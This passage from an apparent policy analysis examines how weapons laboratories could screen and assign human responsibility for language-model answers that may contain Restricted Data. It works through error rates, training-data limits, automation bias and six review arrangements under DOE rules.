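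| 0.03 percent | 285 | 15 | 9,997 | 3 percent |

The rate in the last row is about the same as the rate for the pages in DOE's 2007 report to Congress. At that rate, DCs would open about 36 flagged answers for each one that contained RD.

The program would still save a lot of work. With a base rate of 1 percent, DCs would read 19,400 answers instead of a million. At 400 words an answer, the reading would take one DC about 108 working days instead of 5,600.

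A laboratory could also choose to flag more answers. If it adjusted the program to catch 99 percent of the RD, and accepted that 5 percent of harmless answers would be wrongly flagged, the misses would fall from 500 to 100, but the DCs would have 59,400 answers to read, about three times as many. This may well be worthwhile on a classified network, where a false alarm only adds to the DCs' reading and the user can usually keep working with the answer while waiting for the DC.

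A test of a few hundred prompts is too small to show whether a program is good enough to do the first reading. A program that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless text would still raise no false alarms on 150 harmless prompts about one time in 20. On 990,000 harmless answers, the same program would raise about 19,800 false alarms.

We can't meaningfully compare the software with human reviewers without knowing how much RD the DCs had to find, which DOE's inspectors didn't record. After the screening, 500 of the 980,600 unflagged answers would contain RD, or about one in 2,000. In the unclassified documents that the inspectors checked at Los Alamos and Sandia, the rate was about one in 100. This 20-fold difference doesn't show that the software is better, because a program that passed every answer unread would leave RD in one of every 100 answers and match the human rate.

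The DCs who read the flagged answers would make mistakes too. If they failed to recognize 5 percent of the RD in them, they would wrongly clear another 475 answers. Together, the program and the DCs would miss 975 of the original 10,000, nearly twice as many as the program alone. (The 5 percent is invented, because nobody has published the real figure.)

### Teaching a program from secret guides

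The rules and examples needed to build a program that recognizes RD are both hard to get. A company building a spam filter, by contrast, can collect millions of examples from its users.

Many of DOE's guides are themselves classified, because a list of what is secret can reveal much of the secret information. Developers without access to classified information can't use these guides, which is why NNSA's list of warning signs was so useful to Anthropic. A program that used classified guides would need at least as much protection as the guides, so it would have to run on a classified network.

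Even there, one program could not easily use all 128 guides, because the Department of Energy separates them by need-to-know, and training a program on all of them would undo that separation. The laboratory could instead train a separate program for each subject, but then none would detect the secret link between a delivery to Building 12 and the Harbor Project if the two facts were in different guides.

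The guides have to be clear, too. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) checked nine guides from the State Department, the Commerce Department and a defense research agency, and found fault with eight, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Two did not give the classification level for each item, and three failed to give specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. None of the nine was a DOE guide, and DOE's have a better reputation. But a DC who finds a vague topic can ask the Classification Office what it means, whereas a program may apply one interpretation to thousands of answers before anyone notices.

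To train and test the program, a laboratory also needs text that experts have already sorted correctly. It has plenty of classified reports, but RD documents usually have no markings on individual paragraphs, so developers would know that a 40-page report contains RD but not where. In the documents from DOE's 2007 report to Congress, seven out of eight pages contained no RD. A program trained on whole documents might learn to recognize the style of a weapons report instead of the RD in it.

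The most valuable examples would be secrets that people have missed, and these are rare. DOE's inspectors found 20 misclassified documents in six years. Its reviewers found 2,766 at the National Archives, but many of those are typed memos from the 1950s and 1960s, which don't look much like a chatbot's answers.

DCs could write or label new examples, but this is slow work for people with other jobs. According to the Department of Energy, even a newly hired guide writer typically spends up to three months reviewing documents full time under experienced reviewers. Labels also go out of date when a guide changes, and experts sometimes disagree, as they did at the Kansas City Plant. If two DCs would mark an answer differently, there is no correct label for the software to learn from.

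### When people trust the program

People who work with a fairly reliable machine tend to stop checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it could affect a screening model in two opposite ways.

A DC might accept the program's flags too readily, and the laboratory would then overclassify. Overruling a red label and a suggested guide topic takes some confidence, especially since nobody is punished for classifying a little too much. But if only 3 percent of the flags are right, as in the last row of the table, the DC may get used to clearing them and clear the next correct one too.

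The unflagged answers are a bigger worry, because no DC sees them. An engineer who gets an answer without a flag may assume that it is unclassified and paste it into an email, when the program has merely failed to find anything. DOE had to explain in both of its keyword booklets what the lists could not do. A laboratory would have to make the same point on every screen, perhaps by leaving the system-high marking on all answers, flagged or not.

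Software also makes a different pattern of mistakes. DOE's 4,600 DCs presumably misunderstood different things, and each person's misunderstanding affected only the documents that person reviewed. A program repeats the same mistake across all the documents it reviews. Its 500 missed answers might all be about one component whose nickname it doesn't recognize, and anyone who worked on that component would see unflagged RD every week.

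To catch such problems, the laboratory could slip answers that it knows contain RD into the DCs' queue and see whether they notice. It could also ask DCs to record their own decisions before they see the program's, and have them read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

The sample would have to be large. With RD in one of every 2,000 unflagged answers, a DC who read 1,000 of them would probably find none, and would learn very little about whether the program was missing 500 or 50. To find ten that contained RD, DCs would have to read nearly 20,000 unflagged answers, slightly more than the number the program had flagged, so checking the program properly would take them about as much time as reviewing the flagged answers.

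## Who could be made responsible for each output?

When a derivative classifier (DC) finds that a document is classified, the DC's name goes on the front page. When a model produces an answer, the answer has no name on it, and nobody has yet decided whether it is classified. A laboratory could assign responsibility for the answer in at least six ways.

The table compares the arrangements for the laboratory in the earlier estimate, where 10,000 users each get 20 answers a day of 400 words each. The figures are based on one answer in 100 containing Restricted Data (RD) and one in 100 leaving the network. The last column includes only the reading that the arrangement itself requires.

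| Arrangement | Who signs | What the signer must know | DCs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything at system high and review what leaves | A DC, for each item that leaves | The subject and its guides | 11, or 22 if two DCs read each item |
| Treat the user as the author | The user requests the review and a DC signs | The user: when to ask. The DC: the subject and its guides | About 550, if half the answers need a review |
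| Let a screening model choose what DCs read | A DC, for flagged answers only | The subject and its guides | About 22 |
| Audit samples | The Classification Officer, for the audit report | How to draw and judge a fair sample | About 6, for 1,000 answers a day |
| Approve a subject area and confine the model to it | The user | The exact boundary of the area | None, except for doubtful answers |
| Restrict the model to fixed forms of answer | The Classification Officer, once for each form | Every value that each field can take | None after the first review |

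### Keeping everything at system high

A laboratory could adopt this arrangement under current rules, because the Code of Federal Regulations doesn't require a DC's authority to mark a working paper. The network can therefore stamp every answer "Secret Restricted Data" automatically. The usual limits on working papers apply, and a DC must also review any answer that someone releases outside the "originating activity".

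Researchers from Livermore and Sandia use the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs OpenAI's model. If one of them sends an answer to a colleague at another laboratory, it has probably left the originating activity, even though it never left a classified network. The share of answers needing review could therefore be well above one in 100.

The laboratory would also need people to train and keep track of the DCs. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022), DOE evaluators found in 2017 that Los Alamos had too few classification analysts and support staff to do this, and the problem was still unresolved in 2019. DOE judged the staffing adequate in August 2021, shortly after the laboratory had changed the analysts' jobs to technical posts to attract experienced scientists.

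The main objection is overclassification. If 99 answers in 100 contain no RD, the network puts a Secret marking on 198,000 harmless answers every day. A working-paper marking only means that nobody has reviewed the text, so this isn't formally misclassification. But the effect is similar for a Navy engineer who needs a harmless paragraph about maintenance and isn't allowed to see RD.

The Department of Energy's order on identifying classified information requires training for derivative classifiers (DCs) to cover the importance of avoiding overclassification and of considering the need to share information. Slow reviews can harm security, because an engineer who expects to wait days for a paragraph to be reviewed may retype it from memory on an unclassified computer without any DC seeing it.

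The markings do little harm while the text stays among people who may see RD. Most of the harm comes when someone has a good reason to send an answer elsewhere and can't get a DC to read it. A laboratory that wanted faster sharing could add DCs to review outgoing text and keep its internal marking rules as strict as before. It should also require them to record what they clear, since DCs at Los Alamos need not keep a record of documents they find unclassified.

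### The user as author

The Los Alamos e-mail rules, which Sinkula describes, are a useful precedent for making users responsible. Purely administrative messages need no review, nor does technical information that has already been reviewed. Other scientific, technical or program information may need review by a DC. Line managers decide when a review is needed and how it works, and the sender must obtain it.

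Much of this would also apply to a user who forwards a model's answer. The duty begins when someone sends a message, whatever its subject. If an answer about parking goes on to mention deliveries of part B, the user can read the whole answer and ask for a review before forwarding it.

The e-mail rules help less with disclosure to the user who asked for the answer. The sender of an e-mail knows what it contains and can stop it before the recipient sees it. But nobody reads a model's answer before the user does, so if it contains something the user has no need to know, the disclosure happens before anyone can review it.

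Users who don't know the sources of a text can certainly be held responsible, fairly, for at least getting it reviewed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, before people get access to potentially RD information, they must learn what counts as such information and that a DC has to review it. A user who pastes an answer about weapon parts into a report without asking a DC has broken a rule that the training covered.

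It would be unfair to hold users responsible for the content as well. An engineer at Plant A can't be expected to recognize a fact from a program they have never heard of. The engineer also can't tell the DC where the sentence came from, whereas a report's author could. The laboratory can partly fix this by attaching the prompt and any retrieved passages to the request for review, but facts from the model's weights would still have no known source.

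The Department of Energy (DOE) order requires employees to get a review for any potentially classified document they "originate", but a user could argue that the model originated the answer. For documents on classified subjects that are meant for the public, the duty covers anything an employee originates, modifies or possesses, so authorship doesn't matter. A laboratory could adopt a local rule that applies this broader wording to all generated text, without waiting for DOE to amend the order.

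The DCs' workload is the biggest weakness. If a weapons laboratory followed UCOR's rule that even unclassified information in a classified subject area needs a review, half the answers might need one, and reading 100,000 answers a day would take about 550 DCs. More likely, users would ask for a review only when an answer looked sensitive, so secrets they didn't recognize would go unreviewed.

### Reviewers with less training, or from the developer

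Los Alamos has tried authorizing staff to classify e-mails and nothing else, through a course called "Email Derivative Classifier." A similar course for generated text would greatly increase the number of people who could review it.

An employee at Los Alamos misunderstood this kind of limited authority. After taking the e-mail course, the employee signed reviews of five other documents, believing the course was enough. A manager had also shown the employee an unofficial list of derivative classifiers that included the employee's name. The official website was little help because one version of its list had not been updated for nine months.

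The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that an authorized DC reviewed the five documents again and found that all of them had the right markings. Five documents are too few to show that a short course is sufficient, and these may have been easy to classify. The case does show that a laboratory would need software that rejects a signature from someone without the right authority. Los Alamos had such controls in its two online review systems, but documents for internal use didn't have to go through either.

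The rules would also allow the developer's cleared staff to be reviewers. Contractor employees can be DCs, and under DOE's order a field office's Classification Officer can appoint DCs for another organization's documents if that organization's Classification Officer agrees.

But DCs may classify only in subjects where they have expertise. An engineer who helped build a language model knows how it was trained but probably knows nothing about how Plant A makes part B. Teaching the engineer enough about weapons to use the guides would take years and give one more person access to some of the country's most sensitive information.

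A company that sells a model also has a conflict of interest, because it benefits if reviewers hold up few of its answers. The laboratories' DCs have a milder conflict, because they often review their colleagues' work. Livermore deals with this by barring DCs from reviewing their own files for transfer off the classified network.

Developers would be more useful as people DCs can consult. They could explain which document collections the model was trained on and what changed in the latest version. But they often couldn't trace a sentence to its source, so a DC who needed to know where a figure came from might learn no more from the developer than from the user.

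### Screening and auditing

The 95 percent screening model from the previous section would flag 3,880 answers a day. About 22 DCs could read them and sign for their decisions. The model would also miss about 100 answers containing RD, and nobody would sign for those or for any other unflagged answer.

The rules give the program no authority to declare text unclassified, but removing the system-high marking from unflagged answers would in effect let it do so. If those answers keep their marking, the program only shows the DCs where to look, much as the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List* does for reviewers at other agencies.

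An audit can measure how often a model's answers contain RD, but it can't stop more than a handful of those answers from getting out. It would take about six DCs to read a random 1,000 of the day's 200,000 answers. They would find about ten containing RD and miss the other 1,990.

The Department of Energy's order gives two statistical standards, ISO 2859 and ANSI Z1.4, as examples for the yearly audits by Classification Officers. Factories use these standards to decide whether to accept or reject a batch of goods. A buyer of bolts can tolerate one bad bolt in a thousand and return a batch that has more. One secret in a thousand published answers would be much harder to tolerate, because nobody can take back a secret after it is published.

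Even so, the audit results could be useful. The annual report must list errors by type. If an audit found that answers about one component contained RD far more often than the rest, the laboratory could block questions about that component or send every answer about it to a DC. But the laboratory would have to catch the problem quickly, because at 200,000 answers a day, a yearly audit could come after 50 million answers.

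The laboratory would also have to include the model's answers in its audit sample. At Los Alamos, internal documents could be selected only if they had gone through the public release system or a database of classified publications. The inspector general therefore recommended checking internal documents periodically, and the laboratory agreed to expand its sample by September 2022. Conversations with a model are also internal documents, and an audit that sampled only finished reports would miss nearly all of them.

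Auditing works best alongside system-high marking, where it can show whether the protection is too strict or too loose before anyone relaxes it. It would be reckless to rely on auditing alone to control text going to the public.

### Approving a subject in advance

At some sites, DOE has approved whole subjects as free of classified information. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Designated Unclassified Subject Areas (DUSAs) Program Information and User's Guide* (1995) lists areas such as human genetics, geothermal energy and particle accelerators. An author whose document falls entirely within one of them can publish it without a classification review. In 1995, this considerably shortened a release process that normally took three days.

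The author takes the DC's place by entering the subject area's code on the release form where the DC would normally sign. The author thus certifies that the document fits the area's definition and that none of the exclusions apply. There must be "absolutely no question" about this, and an author with any doubt has to get a full review. Someone who misuses an area may be banned from using any of them, and may receive a security infraction or other penalties if the document turns out to contain classified information.

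The areas are still in use. Sinkula describes them as the only exception to the Classification Office's review of publications about Los Alamos activities, and in 2021 authors using Los Alamos National Laboratory's release system were asked to choose between a subject area and a full review. Other restrictions may still apply to information within an approved area, as UCOR points out in *Be sure public release items receive appropriate reviews*.

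The general exclusions in the 1995 guide could prevent a laboratory from approving geothermal energy for a model in the same way and letting users publish its answers on the subject. They cover nuclear explosives and "any information derived from a classified program or activity", whether or not the document mentions the connection. If a model was trained on weapons reports, it is hard to see who could be sure that a sentence about hot rock was not derived from a report on underground tests.

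The exclusion could reasonably cover a sentence that the model learned from a public textbook, since that sentence isn't derived from a classified program. But the user has no way to show that the model learned a particular sentence that way. Any doubt means a full review, so the exclusion would hardly ever apply to a model trained on weapons data.

It could work for a separate model that had never been trained on such data and couldn't retrieve it. The remaining danger is that an answer changes subject partway through. A geologist who asks about sensors for deep wells might get three paragraphs on drilling and a fourth on how the same sensors are used in weapons work. The geologist would have to notice the change and know that it crossed the boundary. If one answer in 1,000 did this, a laboratory generating 200,000 answers a day would have 200 of them daily.

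A screening model could help more here than it does with RD, because deciding whether a paragraph is about geothermal energy is much easier than deciding whether it reveals a weapons secret. Developers could also train the model on unclassified examples, without using classified guides. The model could reject anything that seemed to be on another subject, and the user would read the rest and sign for it.

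The areas would still need careful definitions. In the 1995 guide, the area for accelerators covers their design and operation but excludes information about using them to produce tritium for weapons. A program that checked only the general subject would let that information through. Areas approved for one laboratory don't apply at another, so Livermore could not simply adopt a Los Alamos area for its own model.

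### Restricting the form of the answer

The laboratory could limit what the model can write instead of limiting the subject. It might let the model only choose from a list, such as ten categories for repair requests. The Classification Officer could review the list once and sign for every answer chosen from it.

The Department of Energy's exemption for consistent printed output is the obvious basis for this. Because a language model's output isn't consistent, a second program would have to enforce the form by discarding any output not on the list.

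It is less clear whether the newer regulations keep the exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a review of output marked as RD unless the output is a properly marked working paper or a finished product that an authorized person has already reviewed. It doesn't mention consistent output. A laboratory could argue that the Classification Officer's review of the form counts as a review of every answer in that form. It would be wise to ask DOE before relying on this argument.

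Even short answers can reveal secrets. A model that can reply only "yes" or "no" could confirm the production figure at Plant A, and a category that is harmless alone could become sensitive beside the name of a particular project. An output with five fields, each with ten permitted values, has 100,000 possible combinations. The Classification Officer couldn't examine each one, so they would have to choose fields that are harmless in any combination.

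Fixed forms therefore suit tasks such as sorting requests or tagging documents. They would be of little use to an engineer who wants to know why a bracket cracked, and explanations are the main reason to have a language model.

### Letting software decide

All six arrangements leave the decision about a particular document to a person, or rely on a decision a person made in advance. DOE would have to change several rules to let a program decide on its own whether a new answer contained RD.

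The Department of Energy's order defines a derivative classifier as "an individual" and allows only individuals with the right authority to classify anything. The Code of Federal Regulations similarly refers to "each person" who classifies Restricted Data. It also requires derivative classifiers to have subject expertise and to retrain every two years, which makes sense only for people. These requirements count against the argument that a program could hold the role because agencies may designate derivative classifiers by position instead of by name.

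DOE would therefore need to create a new kind of authority for software and specify who could grant it. The Director of the Office of Classification seems the natural choice. The rules would have to set a maximum error rate, require a new test whenever the program or a guide changed, and specify what goes in the classification authority block. The program's name and version would help investigators, but a reader who wanted to challenge the decision would also need a person's name.

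That person would probably be the official who approved the program, who would answer for some 50 million decisions a year at the laboratory in the table. If DOE gave that official the same protection from penalties that DCs have, and the program had passed its tests, nobody would be at fault for an individual mistake. This might be acceptable for harmless text, but an investigator looking into the release of a weapon's dimensions would want to know who made the decision.

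A laboratory might avoid a full rewrite by requesting an exemption, or an "equivalency", which replaces a requirement with other measures. Under the order, the manager of a field office must explain in writing why the request is needed and, for an equivalency, describe the other measures. For the weapons laboratories, the Classification Officer of the National Nuclear Security Administration decides after consulting the Director. The Code of Federal Regulations has a separate procedure for exemptions from its provisions, and the laboratory would probably have to follow both procedures.

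Text with no technical or programmatic content is the best candidate for such a request. DCs can already call it unclassified without finding a guide topic, and administrative e-mails need no review at all. A program that cleared only this kind of answer would free DCs for harder work and let people share meeting notes without waiting. It would have to check the whole answer as well as the question, since an answer can include material the question didn't ask for.

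An exemption from DOE's rules would not remove duties that Congress has imposed. Under the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), the Secretary of Energy must ensure that any department document containing National Security Information is reviewed for RD before release or declassification. The section doesn't specify that a person must do the review, so DOE could argue that a program's check was enough. But Congress added the requirement in December 2025 to prevent accidental releases of RD, and the department would need much better evidence of the program's accuracy than anyone has published.
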